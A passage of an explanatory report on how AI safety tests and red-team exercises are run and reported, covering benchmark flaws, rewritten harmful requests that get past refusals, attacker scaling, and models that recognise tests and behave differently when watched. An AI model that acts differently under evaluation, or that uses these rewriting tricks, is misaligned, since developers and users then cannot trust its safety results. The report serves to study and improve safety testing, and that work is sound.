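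The forecasts only cover deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They also assume that later requests resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. The first assumption can fail even with ordinary users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used the same kind of forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, to predict how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. The paper shows that this can happen when a rare kind of request is missing from the test but appears in deployment. Real prompts are probably more varied than requests that one model wrote from a single instruction, which would explain why fewer of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

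### Sampling for rare unsafe answers

Another approach is to search for rare failures directly. Ordinary sampling wastes a lot of computing time because most extra responses to a harmful request are near copies of the same refusal. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, generate only the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses to a request. They keep a smaller group of reasonably probable responses that differ in meaning, using the model's activations to measure the differences. They then extend these responses, discarding more if necessary, until they have 16 or 64 complete ones.

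They tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 100 requests from each of four benchmarks, and counted an attack as successful on a request if any complete response was harmful.

| Method | 16 complete responses | 64 complete responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse sampling | 83% | 96% |

Completing all 1,024 responses gave about the same attack success rate as completing the 64 diverse ones, and the diverse method took only 8% to 29% of the time. But reporting only 16 responses would understate the effort, because the method began with 1,024. The rates also depend on one automated classifier, and choosing unusual responses may favour ones it misclassifies. One published example of an unsafe response is barely intelligible.

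The responses were still useful for training. Hajra and colleagues trained a model to avoid the harmful responses that each method had found, then sampled 64 new responses per request. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 24% after training on the diverse responses, and to 36% after training on ordinary ones.

Even heavy sampling can miss harmful responses that a small change of wording would elicit. On AdvBench, Qwen3-32B gave a harmful response to 15% of requests with 64 ordinary samples per request, and to 56% with 1,024. Adding a short, agreeable phrase to the end of each request raised the figure to 99% with only 64 ordinary samples.

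Diverse sampling finds failures but doesn't estimate how often users will encounter them, because it favours unusual responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful response with importance sampling. The method alters a model's activations to make harmful responses common, samples from the altered model, and corrects for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. This can give a precise estimate from far fewer samples, but only for the requests a tester chooses.

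### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that the published code often leaves out the calculation. In nine documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. To interpret a rate, a reader needs at least the following.

- Attempts per goal: how many responses the testers generated, including any they discarded, and whether one success was enough. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest plotting the success rate against the number of attempts.
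- Sampling settings: the temperature and any other settings that affect the responses, with results for the plain requests under the same settings and number of attempts.
- Stopping rule: whether testers stopped at the first success, after a fixed number of attempts, or when they ran out of ideas.
- Judge: its version, instructions and threshold, its error rates for each model and attack, and whether it also guided the attack.
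- Uncertainty: the raw counts, a confidence interval, and what the testers treated as one independent test.

A report of a zero result could take two sentences: "We sent the model 1,000 independently chosen requests, sampled one response to each at temperature 1, and had two specialists read every response. They found no harmful responses, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful responses to requests of this kind is 0.3%, assuming the specialists missed nothing."

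## Do safety tests resemble real misuse?

Passing a safety test is evidence only about requests like the ones tested, however many tests a developer runs. A safety test therefore needs content validity, which means that its items represent what it is supposed to measure. The requests should be wrong to fulfil and should resemble what people who misuse a model would ask. Even a realistic request can give a misleading result if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would with a real user.

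### Requests that are harmless to answer

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. They reported success rates of 31% to 52% without any jailbreak, depending on the model, and of 80% to 94% for some categories, including adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless. The adult content category, for example, included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers, and no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid answering them.

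They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. It banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific groups. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly harmless. Several began with "Can you", so a model could take them as questions about its abilities. One asked whether the model could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could and asked for details, apparently assuming they were for a marketing campaign. It refused the request that clearly broke the policy, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

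Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked best for political activities, with success rates above 80% despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, since most of the "successes" may have broken no rule. A bookshop would make the same mistake if it asked its chatbot "Can you tell me how the novel ends?" and counted "Yes, but I won't" as a spoiler. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining harm first, then checking that an answer to each request would meet the definition.

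### Alarming words and near-duplicates

Some test sets have the opposite fault: their requests are so blunt that a model can easily refuse them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, which many later sets are based on. Phrases such as "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft" recur often. They argue that even unskilled criminals rarely incriminate themselves like this. They offer no sample of real misuse to support the claim, and it probably depends on the threat model. A teenager acting on impulse might ask bluntly, while a fraudster who expects a refusal would be more careful.

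They also looked for near-duplicates by turning each request into a vector and calculating the cosine similarity of every pair. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal-sized sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its requests were duplicated, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems in its comparison sample.

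Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates in AdvBench, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, which reduced the 520 requests to 207. If a model refuses all 520, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of about 0.6% when every request counts as an independent test, but about 1.4% when each group counts as one test.

### What happened when the alarming words were gone

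Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests to remove the alarming wording but keep the same purpose. They sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (replaced by Claude Sonnet 4 for StrongREJECT's requests). The table gives the average attack success rate after one rewrite per request.

| Test set | Requests used | Original wording | Rewritten |
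|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

GPT-4o gave harmful answers to none of the original AdvBench requests, but to 81% of the rewritten ones. Golchin and Wetter had developed their method on the other two sets, so the StrongREJECT results test whether it also works on requests that weren't used to develop it.

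A rise this large could be misleading if the rewriting had made the requests harmless, so the judge compared each response with the purpose of the original request and gave a lower harm rating if the rewritten version had lost that purpose. Responses to the rewritten requests also had to be practical enough to use in the real world, a stricter standard than the one applied to the original requests.

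GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged whether they had kept their purpose. Golchin and Wetter compared its judgments with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 responses. It agreed with them on safety 90% of the time and on practicality 94% of the time. Even if every disagreement about safety were a false alarm, most of the rise would remain. The practicality figure is less reassuring because the judge called nearly all unsafe responses practical, and a judge that always gave the more common verdict could also have scored well. Pairs of experts agreed on practicality only 77% of the time. The experts read the models' responses, so their verdicts test the rewritten requests only indirectly.

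The experiment is good evidence that these models would help with many of the same harms when asked differently, but weaker evidence that alarming words explain the original refusals. The rewriting also changed the setting of the requests, which can work as a jailbreak by itself. A cleaner experiment would change only the words. Still, the result is consistent with the past-tense result, and mismatched generalisation would explain both.

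Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could gain business if developers lost confidence in free public test sets. They published their prompts and settings, so others can check the result. The models they tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

### How test sets lose the user and the setting

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, and their answers help explain these faults. Ten reused existing datasets, in some cases because using the same requests as earlier papers would allow a fair comparison. They also inherited the datasets' repetition and their definitions of harm, which they rarely questioned. One said that BeaverTails, a set with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, consisted mostly of rewordings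 of the same actions. Another had noticed the near-duplicates in AdvBench.

Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested only single messages, although an attacker can hide their purpose by spreading a request over several messages. The interviewees also tended to assess risk for people in general, without asking who would use the model or who might get hurt. A test that doesn't specify a user can't show whether an answer that is harmless for most adults could be dangerous for a child.

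Judgments about harm also depend on location. One researcher working abroad struggled to decide whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed from that in his home country. Another, building a dataset about stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third said that only a professional can judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate, but none of the 22 researchers had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

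Four studies collected conversations between people and models instead of starting from a list of harms. In one, researchers sorted users' attempts to "tame" a social chatbot into six kinds of risk. This approach can reveal harms that nobody thought to list, but the sorting depends on the researcher's judgement.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited their interviewees through public datasets and code. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The study is therefore better evidence of how researchers make public test sets than of how large developers test privately.

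### When a model recognises a test

Reasoning models sometimes write sentences such as "the user may be testing my boundaries" in their chain of thought before answering. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise tests. Models sometimes recognise a test without saying so in their text. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and could separate test prompts from those of real users. The probes also correctly identified existing safety evaluations as tests.

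Stated awareness of being tested has become more common. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed it in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. In work described in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend in open models and found that this awareness inflates measured safety.

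In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests from FORTRESS, a set of requests about threats to national security and public safety. An automated grader sorted the responses by references to being tested in the model's reasoning.

| What the reasoning mentioned | Responses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
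| A test of the model's abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The model mentioned a test in about a third of its responses, but that share isn't typical because Zhuang and Aranguri picked the requests that most often prompted such remarks. The refusal rates don't establish that suspecting a test causes the model to refuse, since an especially blatant request could make it do both. When each request counts equally, the gap in refusal rates between "no test" and "a test of its safety" shrinks from 45 percentage points to 35, so differences between requests explain part of the gap.

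### Does recognising a test cause refusals?

Zhuang and Aranguri tested for a cause by editing the model's reasoning. They took responses that mentioned no test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a remark about being tested, and had the model continue from that sentence 50 times for each of 52 requests. Two remarks, one about following complex instructions and the other about the ability to refuse, led to compliance rates 21.9 percentage points apart. But one passage in the paper reports that remarks about safety tests increased compliance, and another reports that they led to more refusals than remarks about ability tests. Because these accounts conflict, the experiment suggests that the remarks affect compliance, but not which kind makes the model safer.

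Other studies disagree about whether such remarks matter much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises two. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness raised the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, an open model, on FORTRESS. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open reasoning models. The choice of requests may explain some of the disagreement. If a model already refuses nearly everything in a test, suspicion can hardly raise its refusal rate, while FORTRESS requests leave plenty of room for an increase.

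Aranguri and Bloom had Kimi K2.5 continue from just before and just after the sentence that mentioned a test, and found that the sentence changed the outcome. When Zhuang and Aranguri tried this with Qwen3-32B, the model mentioned a test again in 66% of the continuations that started before the sentence. The request and the earlier reasoning had apparently already led the model towards the idea of a test, so deleting the sentence removed only the explicit mention of it.

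A second method, steering, changes the activations associated with recognising a test. Anthropic has used it in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content. A later Anthropic system card, quoted in the discussion thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one such direction moderately increased misbehaviour. Suppressing other directions, including random ones, had much smaller effects. Both results come from audits of general conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models refuse harmful requests.

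Steering may also weaken refusals directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then held those neurons at their average activity in the rest of the reasoning. Holding 5,000 neurons this way almost stopped the model from mentioning tests. Holding more also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

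Feng and colleagues then looked only at questions where the model did not mention a test, either with or without the change. Holding 30,000 of the neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of random neurons lowered them to 54.5%. Something other than the missing remarks must have caused the larger drop.

To find out what else lowered the refusal rate, they repeated the change but left intact the part of the network's output along the refusal direction, which they had calculated separately. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals came back. If the original change lowered the refusal rate by ten points, roughly five came from weakening refusal directly. The loss of remarks about tests explains at most one point, and unspoken recognition of the test at most four or five. A developer who steers a model away from "test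 awareness" and sees it comply more often can't assume it would comply as often with real users.

Feng and colleagues studied refusals in only one model, and other models may respond differently when they recognise a test. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem note that some reasoning models may comply more readily when nothing real seems to be at stake. Tests could overstate the danger of those models.

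A model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a coding model to add a certain kind of annotation more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled its reasoning until no mention of testing remained, and it still added the annotations 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. Because both models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that behaviour can change without any remark, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

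### Public benchmarks and private ones

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark and inspect its contents. Outsiders found the harmless political requests and the near-duplicates because they could read the test sets. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues removed 100 copyright requests from HarmBench after deciding they were mislabelled.

But developers can also train on public test requests, deliberately or by accident. Chouldechova and colleagues describe testers who run the same benchmark on two versions of a system, unaware that its developers included the benchmark in the newer version's training data. The benchmark can then no longer show whether the newer version is safer. Training on a description of the tests may be enough to change a score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed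 made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned being tested.

Keeping test requests private and regularly replacing them reduces this risk, but outsiders then can't check whether the requests are harmful, varied or realistic. A developer that writes and grades its own private test also has little incentive to look for flaws in the test that make its model seem safer than it is.

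Replacing the test requests also makes trends harder to interpret. Suppose last year's model failed on 5% of the old requests and this year's fails on 8% of the new ones. Either a less safe model or harder requests could explain the rise. If the tester also runs last year's model on the new requests and it fails on 12%, the new model is probably safer.

A developer can change the requests in a safety test and still compare results over time. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, a tester measuring toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French but the same definition for both. A developer could therefore publish its definition of harm, its method of choosing requests and any requests it has retired, and let an independent reviewer read the ones still in use.

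A secret test can still look artificial, however. A newly written request can be as blunt as anything in AdvBench, and a model may recognise it as a test just as easily. Real conversations are a better source, like the ChatGPT prompts that Yuan and colleagues used to test safe completions. Chouldechova and colleagues note that if requests are drawn from real use, a difference in failure rates between kinds of harm would reflect how the system behaves in practice. But a sample of ordinary traffic will contain few skilled attackers, if any, so a developer has to find people who can act as skilled attackers.

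## What distinguishes a strong red-team exercise from a weak one?

How skilled red-teamers need to be, and what they should do, depends on what the developer wants to learn. The developer may want to find unknown failures, measure how often a system fails, compare two systems, or support a decision to release one. An exercise designed for one purpose can work poorly for another.

### What the exercise is for

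Testers looking for unknown failures should follow hunches, share tricks and move on once an attack has worked. But these habits make a measured success rate unreliable. If testers pick goals they expect to achieve, the rate reflects their choices, and if they share tricks, their results are no longer independent. To measure the rate, they need a representative sample of goals and the same number of attempts at each.

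Microsoft's AI red team has worked in both ways. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team connected a language model to speech software to build an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. One working version was enough to show that such a scam was possible. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team sent each prompt 50 times and recorded the genders of the people in the pictures.

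To compare two systems, testers need to put similar effort into attacking each. Replaying attacks developed against the older system favours the newer one, as OpenAI acknowledged when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

A release decision depends on whether misuse would be hard enough for the people the developer is worried about. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. In it, a developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort misuse would take, then puts the estimate into a risk model. A success rate alone can't support such an argument, because misuse with a 5% success rate is much easier if each attempt takes a minute than if it takes a month.

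### A threat model and a definition of failure

Microsoft's team describes each attack by the system, the person carrying it out, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The team starts with the impact and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. That person need not be malicious. In one operation, the testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who wasn't looking for it, and a test that imitates only attackers would miss such cases.

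Tools that don't fit the threat model can make a system look safer than it is. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design Threat Models and Tools* gives the example of a bank, where lockpicks could spoil a test of the employees by making them suspicious.

Researchers often make different assumptions about what an attacker can do. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises, including the 2022 studies by Perez and Ganguli. Some papers assumed an attacker who can only send prompts, and others assumed one who can tamper with the training data. A defence that stops harmful prompts may not protect against tampered training data.

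The developer also needs to define failure before testing starts. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning each rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. For example, a ban on using the model for cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Someone still has to decide how much help counts as a failure. In Bin Safi's study, later decisions about borderline replies considerably changed one judge's rate of non-refusals. A developer who makes those decisions after seeing the results can choose the more flattering figure, even unintentionally.

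Feffer and colleagues list questions to answer when planning a red-team exercise, including what threshold of risk is acceptable. A company that doesn't set this threshold beforehand can justify accepting almost any result.

### How much the attacker's ability matters

Human skill is hard to study in a controlled experiment, so Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as the attackers. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that none would refuse to take part, and ran four kinds of attack on 29 target models, covering more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and an attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked.

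The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 62%, and fell quickly above that point.

To describe the pattern, they converted scores and success rates with the logit function, logit(*p*) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], and defined the capability gap as

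gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For a typical target, the fitted line was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker that scores 62% would succeed on 51% of requests to a target that scores 50%, 31% of requests to one that also scores 62%, and 9% of requests to one that scores 80%. A weak attacker's failure against a strong model is therefore expected, and is little evidence that a better attacker would fail too.

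MMLU-Pro is a crude measure of how well a model attacks or defends. Four early Llama models resisted much more capable attackers than the formula predicts, probably because of their safety training, and the researchers left them out of the typical line. Attackers' success correlated most closely with their social science scores, which might mean persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. But models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, so the correlation is only weak evidence for this.

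Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. No people took part in the experiment. The researchers treat a human tester as a model with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, and assume that the four attacks represent what people do. They acknowledge that people keep learning, and can reuse a trick that worked for one request on many others. The results from pairs of models deserve more weight than the forecast.

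### Time and access

In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers and visitors to a public event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies' exercises with experts lasted six or seven months. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the easiest harms to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untried. Adding more testers under the same time limits would not have solved this problem.

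Experts sometimes also received a version of the model without its safeguards. CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop it held with researchers, officials and companies, suggests including such a version whenever an exercise is meant to test safeguards. If neither version gives a usable answer, the model may lack the knowledge, and the test shows little about its safeguards. If only the version without safeguards gives a usable answer, the safeguards probably blocked it in the other.

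Knowing what a model can do also saves effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise against testing a small model with Base64-encoded requests if it can't read Base64. That decision should be reconsidered when the developer releases a more capable version, since the earlier model's inability to read Base64 may have been its only protection against such requests.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers also need to be able to change their methods, as they did in OpenAI's adaptive tests of Astra. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) traces the case for adaptive testing to work on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues showed in that field that a defence has to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that strong adaptive attacks get past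 defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

An adaptive attack can be simple. Some researchers compute gradients, which show how each small change to a prompt would affect the output, but this normally requires full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well or better. For example, they could often get past one model's refusals by putting the instructions in an image, as Broomfield and colleagues did in their tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to evade a phishing detector, where the attackers used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

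This is a team's experience, not a controlled comparison, and it applies best to products that attackers can reach only by sending prompts. Someone who has downloaded a model can also compute its gradients or remove its safety training by fine-tuning. A strong exercise uses the methods available to the people in its threat model and lets the testers change those methods as they learn.

### People and automated attackers

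The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from the security company Dreadnode. Its website, Crucible, sets puzzles in which users try to make a language model break its rules, for example by giving away protected information. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles.

| How a user attacked a puzzle | Share solved |
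|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 69.5% |
| Automation only (160 cases) | 76.9% |
| A mixture of both (187 cases) | 63.1% |

About 2% of individual attempts succeeded, and 41.1% of users never solved a puzzle. When people working by hand succeeded, they were often faster than those using automation, and 5.2 times faster on some puzzles that called for creative reasoning. Crucible confirms each solution with a signed digital token, so these figures don't depend on a fallible judge.

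They don't show that automation caused the higher success rate, though. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled and more persistent. The sorting rules may also have favoured automation. Mulla and colleagues started by labelling every session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who gave up almost at once counted against the manual method. (People who solved a puzzle in three tries counted in its favour.)

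*The Attacker Moves Second* gives further reasons why human and automated attackers are difficult to compare. Open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, so the average entrant's performance is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do. Automated methods may make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, so neither equal attempts nor equal hours is clearly a fair basis for comparison.

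A developer can use both human testers and automation. Microsoft's team uses PyRIT, its own open-source tool, to vary prompts, run known attacks and score responses. People still decide which risks matter, recognise new kinds of harm and combine weaknesses in different parts of a product. An exercise that uses only automation will cover many variations of the attacks its designers thought of, but may miss others.

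### Languages, domains and the rest of the system

Results in one language may not hold in another. After pretraining, Microsoft trained its Phi-3.5 models only in English, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. All three are widely used, and the team says rarer languages need more study. Broomfield and colleagues' mixed results in Welsh and Tamil support that caution. Translating English test requests isn't enough because what counts as harmful varies between countries.

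Microsoft has sought some of this knowledge outside the company through its External Red Team Alliance, a partnership with universities and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

Testers also have to decide how much of the product to attack. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that testing whole systems should take priority over testing the model alone. In one of Microsoft's cases, the team found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated component, through which an attacker might have reached internal resources. Testing only the language model would not have revealed the fault.

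A test of the whole product may not show which safeguard stopped an attack. The AI Security Institute therefore accepts evidence from tests of all the safeguards together and from tests of each one. Companies may also offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends separate results for each major version of the service.

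Some critics want testers to look beyond the software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical faults in models, and *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) would extend testing to the organisation that builds the model and the society that uses it. A tester might, for instance, report a dangerous answer on a Friday night and measure how long the organisation takes to act.

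### Expert judges and a baseline without AI

Microsoft's team found that language models are good at judging simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team turned to specialists. The team is also working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for conversations with distressed users. Specialists are most useful when they are involved from the start, because they know which step of a harmful project is hardest and can aim the test at it.

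Even a correct and dangerous answer may add little to what an attacker could already find. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute then called itself, planned human uplift evaluations, which compare what people can do with an AI system and what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. In the simplest design, an organiser divides similar people at random into two groups and gives only one of them the model:

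uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 30% of people with access to the model and 25% of people without it complete a task, the uplift is five percentage points. Reporting only the 30% would make the model look far more dangerous.

A baseline is less important when the aim is to find out whether refusals work. Feffer and colleagues note that researchers often ask models how to build a bomb, even though related information is on Wikipedia. Developers say their models shouldn't answer this question, so an answer shows that the safeguard failed, whether or not the information adds to the danger.

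### Independence and access for outside testers

An employee who finds a serious fault just before a launch may hesitate to recommend a delay. Feffer and colleagues point out that internal teams have this conflict of interest, while external teams are freer to object but usually can't stop a release. They suggest mixed teams, with a duty to disclose what the testers recommended and what the company did about it. They also cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of respondents from leading AI labs agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

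Independence doesn't make up for poor access. An outside team with a week and a public account may learn less than employees with six months and a model without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's principles allow third parties either to gather the evidence themselves or to check what the developer has gathered.

Researchers who test a model without an agreement with the developer may have their accounts suspended, because testing for dangerous answers can look much like seeking them in the company's monitoring data. The company's terms of use may also forbid the test. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who found an attack that made ChatGPT reveal training data and told OpenAI 90 days before publishing it. After they published, OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms to forbid it. An outsider who wanted to check the fix would then have risked breaking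 those terms.

The legal risk depends on the country and on the test. Asking a chatbot for a harmful essay carries different legal risks from extracting other people's data. A developer can reduce the risk by offering a safe harbour, a written promise not to sue or suspend testers who follow agreed rules. But that promise doesn't stop a prosecutor, or a person whose data the test exposed, from taking action. If researchers avoid the topics most likely to get their accounts suspended, some of the most serious harms will receive the fewest independent tests.

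### Reports and retests

Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, only three published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one released all its attacks. None gave its full cost. There can be good reasons to withhold a working attack, but they don't apply to the budget, the testers' backgrounds or a list of untested risks. Readers need these details, along with the statistical ones described earlier, to judge whether an exercise is relevant to their own use of a model.

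A strong red-team exercise tests the model again after each repair, because a repair can create new faults. Microsoft's team put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair for this reason. A retest should start by repeating the attacks that worked before, which software engineers call regression testing. Passing shows only that the model now resists those attacks, perhaps because it has learned to recognise their wording. New testers should then look for ways around the repair, and someone should check that the model still answers harmless requests.

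### Where published guidance agrees and differs

OWASP, a non-profit software security group, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* in October 2026. The manual divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the points of attack, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, says persistence covers attacks whose effects outlast one conversation, such as those that corrupt an agent's memory. The table compares the manual with three other sets of advice.

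| Guidance | Where to start | What the results are for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | A requirement that the safeguards must meet | Deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Microsoft's team | The harm a particular product could cause | Finding weaknesses for product teams to repair |
| CSET | A clear statement of what the exercise measures | Describing what can happen under specific conditions |
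| OWASP | A plan and a map of the system | Reproducible findings and better defences |

All four favour a stated scope and repeated testing, but they differ on how far to standardise the work. CSET wants exercises to be comparable, so that people can say whether one system was red-teamed better than another. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want teams to communicate their methods clearly, but they warn that individual frameworks are often too restrictive and invite others to use only the helpful parts of theirs. A shared procedure makes results easier to compare, but testers who follow it closely may all miss the same things.

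They also give different weight to quantitative measures. Microsoft leaves benchmarking to other teams so its red team can look for harms that no benchmark covers. The AI Security Institute treats benchmarks and red-teaming as two kinds of evidence for the same decision. According to NeuralTrust's account of a July draft, the OWASP manual includes attack success rates and false positive rates in its reporting phase. CSET says that red-teaming as currently practised can't quantify a model's risks, but proposes measuring how many characters or words an attacker has to change to defeat each version of a model. That count doesn't measure how much the meaning of a request changes, because one new word can alter it completely and a long rewrite may leave it intact.

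The Institute's process ends with a decision about whether the evidence is sufficient. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the work of securing an AI system is never complete, and the practical aim is to make an attack require more resources than it is worth. These positions are compatible if a decision to release expires when the model, its safeguards or the known attacks change. The Institute asks for regular reassessment, and GovAI wants developers to report how they reassess safeguards after new findings. GovAI also says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work.

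### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues say that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They accept that companies may do effective work in private, but object to the use of a vague term to reassure regulators and the public. All six exercises they reviewed found problematic behaviour, yet none led to a decision against release, and it was often hard to tell whether the company had dealt with the problems.

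Evidence from the commercial market gives this complaint some support. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers can't tell whether a supplier tests how a system really behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* lists warning signs to help them.

One reproducible failure is informative even when nobody knows how often it occurs. If a company claims that its model never reveals customers' addresses, a single repeatable conversation in which it reveals one disproves the claim. The company can start fixing the problem without knowing how many users it would have affected. Feffer and colleagues' own review supports this, since in every case they reviewed, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

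The reply doesn't defend an exercise that found nothing. As CSET puts it, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. The charge of theatre is therefore strongest against a company that announces a clean result without describing who the testers were, how long they had or what methods they used. It is weaker where findings lead to fixes, as when the AI Security Institute's reports led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers.

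### One chatbot, two exercises

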